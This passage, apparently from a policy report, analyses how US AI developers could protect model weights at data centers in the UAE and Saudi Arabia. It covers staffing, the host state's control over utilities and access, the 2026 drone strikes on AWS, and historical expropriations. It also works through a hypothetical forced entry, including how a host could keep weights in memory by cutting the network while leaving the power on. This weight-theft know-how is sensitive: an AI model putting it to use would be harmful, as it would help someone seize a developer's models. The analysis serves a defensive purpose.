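| US personnel only | The host has no employee near the servers | Staff need visas and live under local law | Most expensive; could conflict with Saudi quotas |
| Mixed pairs | Each person can stop or report the other | Fails if the American doesn't understand the work | Up to twice the staff for paired tasks |
| Remote administration, local hands | No local employee needs an administrator account | The engineer can't fully see what the technician does | Cheapest; fits the quotas |

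An all-American staff makes most sense for a small, locked area that holds unreleased models. Host-country employees could still run the power, cooling and outer gates, and those jobs would help meet the quotas. Keeping dozens of skilled Americans in the country would be difficult. The 84 server technicians in the earlier example would need housing, those who left would need to be replaced, and a company might gradually fill vacancies with local hires. American companies can also employ non-Americans, so some of the AWS personnel who run its AI Factories could be Saudi or Emirati.

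Mixed pairs most resemble the escort system, and its failure suggests how to design them. Both members of a pair need to know how to repair a server, and the American must be able to halt the job. They should also have different employers, as with two-person approval of administrator access. The operator could reserve pairs for the riskiest tasks, such as opening a server that holds a loaded model or removing a drive. Pairing all 20 technicians on duty would raise the minimum staff from 84 to 168.

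Under the Pentagon's escort system, a trusted person did the typing for an untrusted expert. With remote administration, the expert is the trusted engineer in the United States, and a less trusted technician handles the hardware. The engineer can remove the readable copy of the weights by shutting a server down, and can confirm that the server is empty before anyone opens it. But the technician could add a hidden component before the machine restarts, and a camera might not show it. Protecting against this would require technical limits on what an administrator or a tampered server can read.

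This plan suits a site that serves customers with older models, whose theft would harm the developer less. It also depends on the connection to the United States, because if the link fails, a local employee will probably be the one who uses the emergency account on site. None of the companies at Stargate UAE or the Saudi sites has said publicly which plan it will use.

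## What can the host control from outside the data hall?

Even a site staffed entirely by Americans needs electricity, water, network cables, visas, deliveries and protection from attack. The host country can grant or withhold all of these without an account on any server. Some of these powers only let the host stop the machines, but others could help it learn about the work inside or get a person or an altered part into the building.

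### Stopping a model is not the same as taking it

Cutting the power stops a model but doesn't give anyone its weights. The readable copies in the chips' memory disappear soon after the power goes off, and properly encrypted drives can't be read without the key.

A host that wanted the weights would leave the power and cooling on, so that the weights stayed in memory, and cut the network, so that nobody in the United States could shut the servers down or erase them. An operator can prepare for this by programming the servers to switch off after, say, an hour without contact. But a broken cable could then shut down the whole site.

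The table covers a site with an American operator and a local landlord. Its entries are inferences from how such sites work, not a record of what any Gulf government has done.

| What the host controls | Interruption | Observation | Entry or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land lease | Slow, through notice or refusal to renew | Inspections, if the lease allows them | Right of entry under some leases |
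| Electricity | Immediate, unless the site has backup | Total load and its daily pattern | None by itself |
| Cooling water | Depends on the cooling design | A rough idea of the load | Repair work can bring technicians near the servers |
| Fiber routes | Immediate, unless another route exists | Volume, timing and destination of traffic | Little, if the links are encrypted |
| Building systems | Immediate, by stopping the cooling | Camera images, badge records, temperatures | Can unlock doors |
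| Visas and customs | Over weeks, as staff and parts run short | Who arrives, and with what equipment | Inspectors can handle servers before the operator does |
| Guards and police | Can keep the operator's staff out | Everyone and everything that passes the gate | Direct |
| Airspace | Can stop flights or leave the site undefended | Aerial images of the outside | None by itself |

### The lease and the building's own systems

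A landlord who ends a lease normally has to give notice, which leaves the tenant time to erase everything. The landlord's right of entry matters more for custody. Landlords commonly keep the right to enter in an emergency, such as a fire or a burst pipe, even when the lease otherwise keeps them out.

The landlord's computers usually control the cooling, outer doors, cameras and fire suppression. In the UAE the landlord will often be G42's Khazna, which runs most of the country's data centers, according to Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026). An American operator can keep its data hall's locks and cameras off the landlord's network, so that nobody in the landlord's control room can watch the servers or unlock the inner door, but the landlord can still turn off the cooling.

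### Who supplies power and water in Abu Dhabi?

State-controlled companies dominate the supply of the nuclear, solar and gas power planned for the campus. The Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) buys the output of Abu Dhabi's power plants. In April 2025 it signed a 24-year contract with TAQA, a state-controlled energy company, for a 1-gigawatt gas plant called Al Dhafra that will serve data centers. MEES, an energy newsletter, puts the plant's cost at $980 million and its opening in 2027. A 1-gigawatt solar and battery project by Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, will also serve data centers and is due in 2027. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE were finished before either project, so they will presumably use power from the existing grid at first.

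TAQA will own and operate all of the Al Dhafra plant, according to Sustainability ME News. Two Chinese state-owned banks are among the lenders, but lending gives them no role in running it. TAQA's transmission company will build the grid connections to the new customers, Zawya reports.

On-site generation would make the campus less dependent on the grid, though not necessarily on the host. AIGazine, crediting SemiAnalysis, describes four gas turbines at the Stargate UAE site that would deliver about 1 gigawatt in the desert heat. This second-hand account may actually refer to the Al Dhafra plant, since both are gas turbine projects of about the same size. If so, the power station on the site would belong to a state-controlled company. Even a plant owned by OpenAI or Oracle would need gas from a pipeline that the host could close. Diesel generators can cover an interruption, but data centers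 often store only a day or two of fuel, and the host could block further deliveries.

The full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In a summer shortage, the authorities might have to choose between AI servers and household air conditioning. An American operator could find it hard to tell whether a power cut was due to a real shortage or political pressure.

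The host can also use electricity meter readings to infer what kind of work a data center is doing. Power use for inference usually rises and falls with customer demand over the day, while a large training run can draw steady power for weeks. The host could therefore suspect that an "inference" site was training a model, but it would learn nothing about the weights.

How much the water supply matters depends on the cooling design, which Epoch AI lists as unknown for Stargate UAE. Cooling towers evaporate water and need a constant supply, which in the UAE would probably come from desalination plants. A closed loop reuses its liquid and could run for a long time without a refill, although its pumps and chillers still need electricity.

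### What encrypted links hide

Encryption hides the content of the traffic, but the host can still see how much data moves, when, and between which addresses. A terabyte arriving from the United States might indicate that a new model has reached the site. The size and timing of encrypted packets can sometimes give clues to the subject of a conversation with a chatbot.

Encryption does not protect against a cut cable. The think tank CSIS warned that attackers could target "fibre chokepoints" as well as data centers and their energy supply, according to a Reuters story that GDN Online carried as *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*. Running cables along several routes protects against an accident or a single missile, but less against a government that licenses all the carriers.

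A satellite link could serve as an emergency channel. It couldn't carry a large site's normal traffic, but it could easily carry a shutdown command or a 32-byte key. The operator would need the host's permission to use the antenna, and the host could jam the signal.

### Deliveries, visas and guards

Customs officers can hold a shipment of servers and open it, which gives the host time alone with the machines before the operator has seen them. The US National Security Agency has intercepted network equipment, added surveillance implants and sent it on to the buyer, according to a document leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014. Sealed packaging and photographs of each circuit board would help an operator find such changes. Attestation would detect altered firmware more reliably than it would detect an extra component.

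By refusing visas to foreign staff, the host could gradually make an American operator depend on local technicians. No single refusal would look like an attempt to reach the weights, and the host might not be seeking access to them.

The host's police can overrule the guards who decide who passes the gate. An American operator might be allowed to post its own guards at the inner door, but they could not lawfully resist a valid police order. The guards could still raise the alarm, and a few minutes' warning might be enough to shut the servers down.

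### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, which retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. On March 1, drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known military disruption of a major American technology company's data center, as cited in The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

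The best evidence of a host's authority over machines that Americans run comes from the first hours after the Iranian missile strikes on the UAE. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes an AWS status update about one of the UAE sites, where the fire department had shut off both the power supply and the generators. AWS was "still awaiting permission to turn the power back on", so its backup generators did not free it from the local authorities. A fire gives a host's employees a lawful reason to switch off an American company's data center, and often to go inside. An American fire department might well have done the same, and nothing suggests that the Emirati one was abusing its powers.

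The disruption lasted much longer than the fire. Drones disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March, according to The Week's *Amazon confirms drone strike on AWS Bahrain centre* (2026). In early April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported that civil defense crews were fighting a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) cited a source who identified the damaged operation as Amazon's. Kantrowitz (2026) then published parts of an internal Amazon message that described two data center zones as "hard down" and advised employees to give both regions lower priority.

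On September 15 AWS acknowledged that it had permanently lost any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones of its UAE region, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then, many using backups.

This kind of loss would harm an AI lab less if the site only served finished models. The lab would lose chips and perhaps months of service, but it would have other copies of the weights. At a training site, the newest checkpoints might exist nowhere else. The lab could send regular copies abroad, but it would then have to protect those too.

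### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which had been attacked, was not yet public. In a paper published that month, Alexander placed the campus near an industrial zone elsewhere in Abu Dhabi.

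Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks, The Straits Times reported in September, citing Reuters interviews with six people. They originally wanted one campus of about 26 square kilometers. They now seem likely to build a network of data centers across the country, some underground. Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some added protection.

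These accounts come from anonymous sources and describe unfinished plans, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision. G42 said that work was on track but that the project's details were under "continuous review", which is compatible with most of what the sources described.

The plans would change who is near the weights. An American company can pay for thicker walls, but it can't run its own air defenses in Abu Dhabi. The interceptors would presumably belong to the Emirati armed forces, possibly with American help, and their crews might work close to the data halls. Early in the war, the Emirati military counted 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones fired at the country. Airports and water plants need protection too, so the company would have to accept the host's priorities.

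Brookings doubts that even costly defenses would reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones, and says no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety. If too many important clusters end up abroad, Washington may have to make new military commitments to defend them. American forces near a site would make its operator less dependent on Emirati protection, but they could make the site a more attractive target.

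Splitting the campus across several sites reduces the damage from any one strike but creates more perimeters to guard. Each guard position takes 4.2 people to staff around the clock, so keeping two guards at one door takes about eight people, and doing so at five sites would take 42. Each site would also need its own spare parts, repair staff and locked room for old drives, and the cables between sites would run through land that the host controls. An operator that could afford American technicians at one large campus might have to use local ones at several small sites.

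Building underground has mixed effects on custody. A tunnel has few entrances, so the operator can watch them more easily, and outsiders can't photograph the equipment from above. But the host's contractors would build the tunnels, the ventilation and the cable shafts. If American servers shared a mountain with the host's military computers, as they might in the UAE, the Emirati armed forces would probably control the entrance.

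### Who guards a damaged hall?

Neither AWS nor the press appears to have described who guarded the damaged buildings, who entered them first or what happened to the drives. AWS told customers in March that recovery required coordinating with local authorities and confirming that its staff would be safe, so its employees may not have been able to return immediately. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS was "working on replacing the affected infrastructure" in the UAE, so someone must have removed a large amount of equipment or will have to. The condition of the drives is also unclear from AWS's announcement, because a company can lose access to data that is still on a disk.

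The destruction of a data hall poses limited danger to model weights. The loss of power clears the memory, and the developer can act from its home country the same day to block further releases of decryption keys. It can also have every drive at an inference site shredded without losing a model.

A server that looks undamaged is a bigger problem, because someone could have added a component to it if it spent a week in a building guarded only by the host's soldiers. The safest policy is to scrap every machine that was out of the operator's sight, but this would be expensive. By Epoch AI's estimate, each of the two finished buildings at Stargate UAE costs about $3.8 billion, most of it probably for the computing equipment. A company facing that bill would be tempted to test the servers and reuse them.

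Evacuating an undamaged site is even riskier if the servers keep running, because the weights remain in memory after the American staff have left. The operator can prevent this by shutting the servers down remotely before the last employee leaves. But Emirati government offices might depend on the service, and the host could press the operator to keep it running in a crisis.

### Why a host would want to be a reliable landlord

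The UAE has strong reasons not to use most of these powers. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens and that the war was an "economic earthquake" for them. A government trying to reassure foreign investors would hurt itself by cutting off a prominent American tenant. Alexander argues that AI suits the Gulf economies unusually well, since it could reduce their reliance on low-skilled foreign workers and creates demand for their energy. Customers have not given up on the region so far. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, was still optimistic about it after the strikes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*.

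Abu Dhabi also has a growing interest in OpenAI's success. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, the company has signed agreements there covering energy, investment and public services, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they invest, an outage at Stargate UAE would cost Abu Dhabi money as a shareholder and disrupt its own offices. But a large investor and customer can put pressure on OpenAI without cutting the site's power. Brookings worries about such leverage because moving a large site would be slow and costly.

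American sites depend on outsiders too. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws on the public grid as well as its own gas plant, according to Epoch AI. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the grid still served most of the load from US data centers in June 2026. Local firefighters can cut the power in Texas, and the police can enter with a warrant.

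The main difference between Texas and Abu Dhabi is how closely the utility, the landlord and the police are connected. In Texas they are separate bodies, and an operator can challenge any of them in court. In Abu Dhabi the ruling family has influence over all three, so a serious dispute with the landlord might also cause problems with the operator's power supply, visas and guards at the gate.

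## When have host states taken over foreign-run assets, and what followed?

Governments have taken control of foreign companies' oil fields, ports, aircraft and factories many times. There appears to be no public case of a government seizing an AI data center to get a model, so the evidence comes from other industries.

The best-known theory about such takeovers is the "obsolescing bargain", which the economist Raymond Vernon set out in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has invested in a mine or refinery that it can't move, the host can demand more. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that local firms also learn the business over time, so the government needs the foreigners less. Its demands can range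 from higher taxes to expropriation, which means taking foreign-owned property or control of it.

The theory fits mines and oil fields better than factories. Eden and colleagues cite several studies in which manufacturers, especially those with advanced technology, kept their original terms. Hosts could not easily copy these manufacturers' knowledge and wanted their next products too. The economist Thomas Andersson adds that almost all countries stopped nationalizing foreign subsidiaries within about five years of the mid-1970s. This is hard to explain if hosts only grow stronger with time.

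### How well does an AI campus fit the theory?

The land, buildings, substations and cooling plant of a campus are as immovable as a refinery, but the chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, and the replacements come from American companies under US export rules. A host that seized a campus would get aging chips and probably no new ones, which makes the site more like a high-technology factory than a mine.

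Leverage also depends on who paid. In Vernon's theory, the host gains leverage because the foreign investor can't easily withdraw money already spent. At Stargate UAE, G42 is paying for the buildings and probably owns the chips, so much of the money tied up there is Emirati. The United States could demand more from the UAE once the campus is built, because a data hall is worth little without chips. Microsoft has put billions of dollars of its own into the UAE, so it is closer to the foreign investor in Vernon's theory.

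Model weights fit Vernon's account worst. The local competitors he described needed years to learn a foreign company's business, whereas a readable copy of a model would give the host a finished product at once. The developer could still offer or withhold its next model, much as a manufacturer can with its next product.

### Three oil takeovers

Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, taking over the fields and refinery of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The British government held a majority of the company, which later became BP. According to Britain's complaint to the International Court of Justice, *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1951), the two houses of Iran's parliament approved the principle of nationalization on March 15 and 20, and the shah assented on May 1. The court later ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Britain withdrew its technicians and threatened to sue anyone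 who bought the oil, and exports almost stopped. In August 1953, a coup backed by American and British intelligence removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh.

A minister told Parliament that under the 1954 settlement, Anglo-Iranian would keep 40% of a new consortium. It would receive £214 million from the companies that took the other 60%, and £25 million from Iran (Hansard, 1954). Iran's share was only about a tenth of the £239 million total, partly because the two sides had deducted from the company's claim the £51 million it owed Iran, according to a U.S. State Department record. Iran was to pay in ten equal yearly installments from 1957, according to a company statement in The Mossadegh Project's *Agreement Reached with AIOC* (2019).

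Iran had the wells and the refinery but lacked the tankers and foreign buyers to profit from them. A boycott would do less harm to a government that had copied a model for its own use.

Saudi Arabia bought its oil industry gradually. Four American companies, Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Chevron, owned the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco. Arab News recounts that in 1972 the Americans offered to sell 20%, while the Saudi oil minister wanted half. They settled on 25%, to rise eventually to 51%. The 1973 war between Israel and Arab states sped up the takeover. The Saudi share reached 60% in 1974 and 100% by 1980, according to the Saudi Gazette. Saudi Aramco's *1980s*, a company history, says the final purchase took financial effect from 1976. The total price doesn't appear to be public.

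The former owners kept buying Saudi oil and supplying expertise. A new state company formally replaced Aramco only in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role* described the change as part of a 15-year effort. This is the most relevant Gulf precedent, and it suggests that a host might negotiate for control instead of sending soldiers. For example, when a lease or chip agreement came up for renewal, a government could ask for a licensed copy of a model or for more of its own administrators, and the developer might agree rather than lose the site.

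In 2007 Venezuelan President Hugo Chávez ordered foreign companies in the Orinoco heavy-oil projects to give the state a stake of at least 60%. Chevron and several others stayed on the new terms. ConocoPhillips refused, and Venezuela took its stakes that June. Almost 12 years later, in March 2019, a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration center, ICSID, awarded the company about $8.7 billion plus interest. Venezuela's attempt to overturn the award failed in January 2025. By then ConocoPhillips had collected only a small part of what it was owed.

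Chile's 1971 copper nationalization shows that a company can improve its outcome by preparing for a seizure. Eden and colleagues report that Kennecott, an American company with strong domestic and foreign alliances, received nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing at first but settled with Chile's military government in 1974. Kennecott had brought in foreign lenders and customers who would also lose if Chile didn't pay. OpenAI may have some of this protection at Stargate UAE, because a seizure would also hurt Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco.

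### Secret equipment in Iran in 1979

The United States lost two listening posts in northern Iran during the Iranian revolution. American technicians had used them to track Soviet missile tests. At one post, armed Iranians held the technicians until the US embassy arranged their release. The value of the equipment isn't public, but opponents of a new arms treaty with the Soviet Union cited the lost coverage in the Senate. Payment from Iran could not have restored that coverage, though the United States later replaced part of it with posts in China.

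Iran also had 79 American F-14 fighters from an order of 80 worth about $2 billion. It had bought them legally before its government changed hands. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would examine the planes and their long-range missiles, though whether it did is still disputed. Washington cut off spare parts and later shredded many of its own retired F-14s to keep components away from Iran. Iran was still flying some of its planes more than 40 years after the change of government.

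The F-14s resemble chips that G42 or Humain owns outright. A friendly government can buy advanced equipment in good faith and then lose power, and the seller can't take the equipment back. Ending support made the fleet smaller and less reliable but didn't ground it. Servers would also deteriorate without parts, but they could run a copied model for years.

### Leased aircraft in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying hundreds of planes that belonged to foreign leasing companies. European sanctions required the lessors to end the leases by late March. Russia responded with a law that let airlines put the planes on the Russian register and keep flying them. More than 400 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, were stuck in the country.

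An airliner can leave a country in a few hours, but only if the people who control it let it go. AerCap, the largest aircraft lessor, recovered some planes that were outside Russia and wrote off most of those inside. A Russian insurer later paid it $645 million for 17 of the planes left there. In June 2025 the High Court in London ordered other insurers to pay AerCap about $1 billion more.

An American company that owned chips in a foreign data center could be in AerCap's position. Its ownership would be undisputed and the servers would be light enough to fly home, but the host government could stop them at the data center's gate or at the airport. The loss might also be harder for insurers to value than AerCap's missing planes.

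### Taking control without taking ownership

Djibouti's government already owned most of the Doraleh container terminal when it took over operations in February 2018. DP World, a port company owned by Dubai, had a third of the shares and a long contract to run the terminal. Djibouti's president canceled the contract by decree, and the government said the terms harmed the country's sovereignty. DP World won several arbitration rulings in London, including an award of $385 million plus interest in 2019, but Djibouti didn't return the terminal. A separate claim by DP World against Djibouti's port company failed in 2025.

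As at a US-operated site in the Gulf, the owner was local and the operator was foreign. The operator's main asset was the right to run the facility, so it had little to sell once it lost access. Dubai therefore knows from its own experience how such a takeover affects an investor.

The Dutch government took even less from Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Nijmegen chipmaker Nexperia. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions for up to a year. He feared that its technology and production capacity were leaving Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and placed nearly all of the shares under a custodian's control, though Wingtech remained the legal owner.

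China retaliated by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of them. The minister suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures were still in force then.

This case shows that a government with strong courts and close ties to Washington can also take control of a foreign-owned technology company. A host could adapt the method to an AI site by forbidding the American operator to erase a model or remove the chips, on the grounds that hospitals or ministries depended on them. The order would not change ownership, but the operator's local staff could be prosecuted for disobeying it. China's response suggests that cutting off supplies works fastest when the host's industry needs new deliveries every week.

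### What is the Gulf's own record?

The UAE has a good record with American investors. There appears to be no public record of it seizing an American company's operations since the federation was founded in 1971. Abu Dhabi did negotiate majority stakes in its oil concessions during the 1970s, rising to 60% in 1974. Exxon and Mobil, which later merged, were among the foreign companies that kept minority shares in the main onshore concession until it expired in 2014.

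This record is evidence of restraint, but it is weaker evidence of how the state would treat model weights, because few earlier investors had anything the state could copy in secret, and a secret copy wouldn't appear in a list of expropriations. Until a reform took effect in 2021, foreigners outside the free zones also generally needed an Emirati majority partner, so the state had less reason to take companies over.

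From 2017, during a diplomatic crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, a pirate service called beoutQ rebroadcast the sports channels of beIN, a Qatari company. In June 2020 a World Trade Organization panel found that Saudi Arabia had failed to apply criminal procedures to beoutQ. Saudi Arabia argued that its security interests excused its conduct, but the panel rejected that defense for the failure to prosecute. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries dropped the case in 2022 after reconciling. Because beIN came from a rival state, an American lab could probably expect better treatment in normal times, but the case suggests that protection for intellectual property can depend on diplomatic relations.

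### What could an American company do afterward?

The usual legal protection is a bilateral investment treaty, in which two states promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation and let them bring claims to a neutral tribunal. The United States does not appear to have one with either the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Its framework agreements with both countries provide for trade and investment discussions but give companies no right to sue. In April 2025 the UAE cabinet authorized talks on investment protection with 30 countries, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. No agreement with the United States seems to have followed.

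A company can sometimes use another country's treaty by investing through a subsidiary there. ConocoPhillips did this with Dutch companies, since the United States had no investment treaty with Venezuela either. Britain and France have treaties with the UAE, and France and Germany have them with Saudi Arabia. The subsidiary has to be in place before a dispute is foreseeable, or a tribunal may dismiss the claim as an abuse. Saudi Arabia also reserved the right, when it joined ICSID, to keep oil matters and "acts of sovereignty" away from the center's tribunals. The partners in the Gulf projects have not said whether they invest through such subsidiaries.

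A contract can provide for arbitration without a treaty, as Microsoft's agreement with G42 does. An investor that wins then has to find assets to collect from. Embassies and central bank reserves usually have immunity, but a state's commercial property may not. The Gulf states' funds own a great deal in the United States and Europe, which helps the investor collect.

In November 1979 President Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian government assets. This gave Iran a reason to settle, which ConocoPhillips never managed to give Venezuela. The 1981 settlement used part of the money to pay claims through a special tribunal in The Hague, which has awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion.

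Political risk insurance pays when a government takes an investment or prevents its owner from using it. It would suit a company that owned $1 billion of servers in a Gulf data hall. It would probably help a lab less if the host copied its weights, because the lab would still have its model and could keep selling it. The Russian aircraft cases show that insurers may dispute a large claim for years, even when the property is clearly gone.

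The remaining remedies belong to the US government, which could impose sanctions or stop the supply of chips by changing the July 2026 export rule and refusing licenses. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) stresses that the Gulf deals "are not treaties" and proposes writing automatic penalties into them. A host's chip quota would shrink if banned companies or personnel gained access, then recover once inspectors had verified a fix. An automatic penalty is more believable than one that officials must decide to impose during a crisis. Chavez warns that revoking licenses after a violation is expensive and politically damaging, and comes too late to prevent the harm.

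### Why money can't repair a copied secret

An oil field can have only one operator at a time. When a state takes one over, the company loses roughly what the state gains, and a tribunal can estimate the loss from reserves, prices and costs. The state can also give the field back, as Iran partly did in 1954.

If a host state copies a model's weights, the developer loses their secrecy but keeps everything else it had. The host could return one copy and keep another, and no inspector could prove that none remained. A tribunal might not call this expropriation, because treaty claims usually require that the investor has lost most of the value or use of its investment. The developer would also first have to prove that someone had copied the weights, whereas nobody disputed who was running ConocoPhillips' Venezuelan oil fields after June 2007.

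If the lab won anyway, the tribunal could estimate what a license would have cost or how many customers the lab lost. But after a wait as long as ConocoPhillips', the model would be obsolete. Some of the harm could also fall on outsiders. If someone used the stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have no claim in the lab's arbitration.

Remedies protect the buildings and chips reasonably well. They may also deter an armed seizure of the weights, because everyone would notice it, but they do much less against secret copying.

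### Would a "data embassy" help?

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates under another country's legal protection. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007 because it wanted copies of essential state records outside its borders. It was unclear whether the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on embassies, covered servers. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, an Estonian official explains that her country didn't want to be the first to test this in court, so it negotiated a separate treaty with Luxembourg.

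The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) exempts the premises, equipment and data of Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg from search and seizure. Luxembourg's police and soldiers may not enter without Estonia's approval, and Estonia may encrypt its communications. Three arbitrators settle disputes. Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative. The centre is not legally an embassy, and the treaty gives no immunity to the people who work there.

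The Estonian agreement covers only equipment and data that belong to the Estonian state, so similar wording would not protect a private lab's model on chips that G42 owned. It also presumes that Estonia approves entry during a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action. The Emirati fire department cut the power to an AWS site in such an emergency in March 2026.

Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of "hub", each a data center or a physically separate part of one. The table draws on Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

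| Type of hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies | Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's | Required | Immunities for staff, premises, communications, data and technology, as the treaty specifies |
| Extended | A foreign operator and its customers | The foreign country's | Required | Depends on the treaty |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi-based provider | The customer's home country, for customer content | Not necessarily required | Foreign courts have jurisdiction over the content, but Saudi authorities may act against serious harm |

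An American lab or cloud company running its own site would most naturally use an extended hub. That would require an agreement between the US and Saudi governments, and the US government would have to guarantee that the operator followed the relevant laws and good security practice. No such agreement appears to exist. A virtual hub would be easier to set up, but a Saudi-based provider would run it, and rules about which court has jurisdiction would not prevent the provider's administrators from copying files.

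The law also still appears to be a draft. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) described it as a draft in May. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a July survey of new Saudi technology rules, doesn't mention it, and there is no sign that the kingdom had enacted it by early December.

Even if Saudi Arabia enacted the draft law, the Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Pinsent Masons describes a transition period of at least 120 days for moving data elsewhere. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* applies that figure only to virtual hubs and says the treaty would set the period for the other two types. Either period would be long enough to erase a model, provided the government kept its guards outside until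 the period ended.

A treaty binds a state more firmly than a domestic law, which the state can amend alone. The World Economic Forum contrasts Estonia's treaty with Bahrain's domestic law, which lets foreign law apply to approved cloud sites. A domestic law is quicker to put in place than a treaty.

Even full embassy status has failed to protect a site in a crisis. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took hostages, and Iran's new leaders endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice ruled in May 1980 that Iran had to release the hostages and return the building. Iran held the hostages until January 1981, 444 days after their capture, and kept the building. The occupiers also pieced together documents that embassy staff had shredded, and published them in dozens of volumes.

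## If the host forced its way in, would it obtain the weights?

A treaty or contract can't physically keep soldiers out of a data hall, so the result of a break-in would depend on what they found inside. The case below is a hypothetical used to analyze how keys, accounts and machines would interact. No Gulf government appears to have threatened a break-in. In 2025 Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that Gulf states might "even try to seize control of the chips" if AI became important enough to them. It listed this last, after freezing payments and turning back to Chinese suppliers.

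### The case

Relations between the host and Washington collapse over a few weeks. The host then orders troops and engineers into a hall where a US lab's closed model is running. The case starts from these assumptions:

- The site only serves customers, so it holds finished weights and no checkpoints, and the lab has other copies at home.
- The stored files are encrypted, and the lab's key service is in the United States.
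- The servers run without confidential computing, as most inference does.
- The site has 35,000 chips and uses eight for each copy of the model, which makes 4,375 running copies.
- The lab learns of the troops ten minutes before they reach the servers.

The political crisis would give the lab much more than ten minutes' warning. The lab could use that time to withdraw the model, but this would cut off its customers and might worsen the dispute, so its managers would be tempted to wait. Once the troops reached the gate, the operator would have three choices.

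| Action | Effect on running copies | Effect on stored files | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the servers | They disappear as the memory clears | None | Yes, by restarting |
| Revoke the keys | None until the servers stop | They stay unreadable, unless the host has the key from elsewhere | Yes |
| Delete the files | None | They disappear, if the operator finds every backup | Only by sending the model again |

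The lab has to shut down the servers first, because neither revoking the keys nor deletion affects the copies already running. The shutdown has to reach every copy, since a command that reached 99.9% of them would still leave four running. The lab also has to revoke the keys, or someone could restart the servers and the key service might release the keys again. It can revoke them from its home country, even after losing contact with the site. Deletion is the least urgent step as long as the keys are safe.

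### A US operator with the keys held outside the country

Suppose an American cloud company runs the machines. Its guards raise the alarm, an engineer in Virginia shuts down the servers, and the lab stops the release of decryption keys. An hour later, the host has the building, the chips and drives of encrypted files it can't read. Its engineers may get the chips running an open-weight model within a month, but they still couldn't run the lab's model.

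This result depends on the shutdown command reaching the servers. If the troops cut the network and detained the staff before anyone acted, the copies would keep running in a building the host controlled. A timer that switches off servers after an hour without contact would limit the danger. Without one, the lab should assume a capable state would have a readable copy within a month.

The host would also have power over the operator's local employees, some of whom might have administrator accounts. Someone outside the country therefore needs to be able to cancel those accounts immediately.

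### A US tenant on machines that the host company runs

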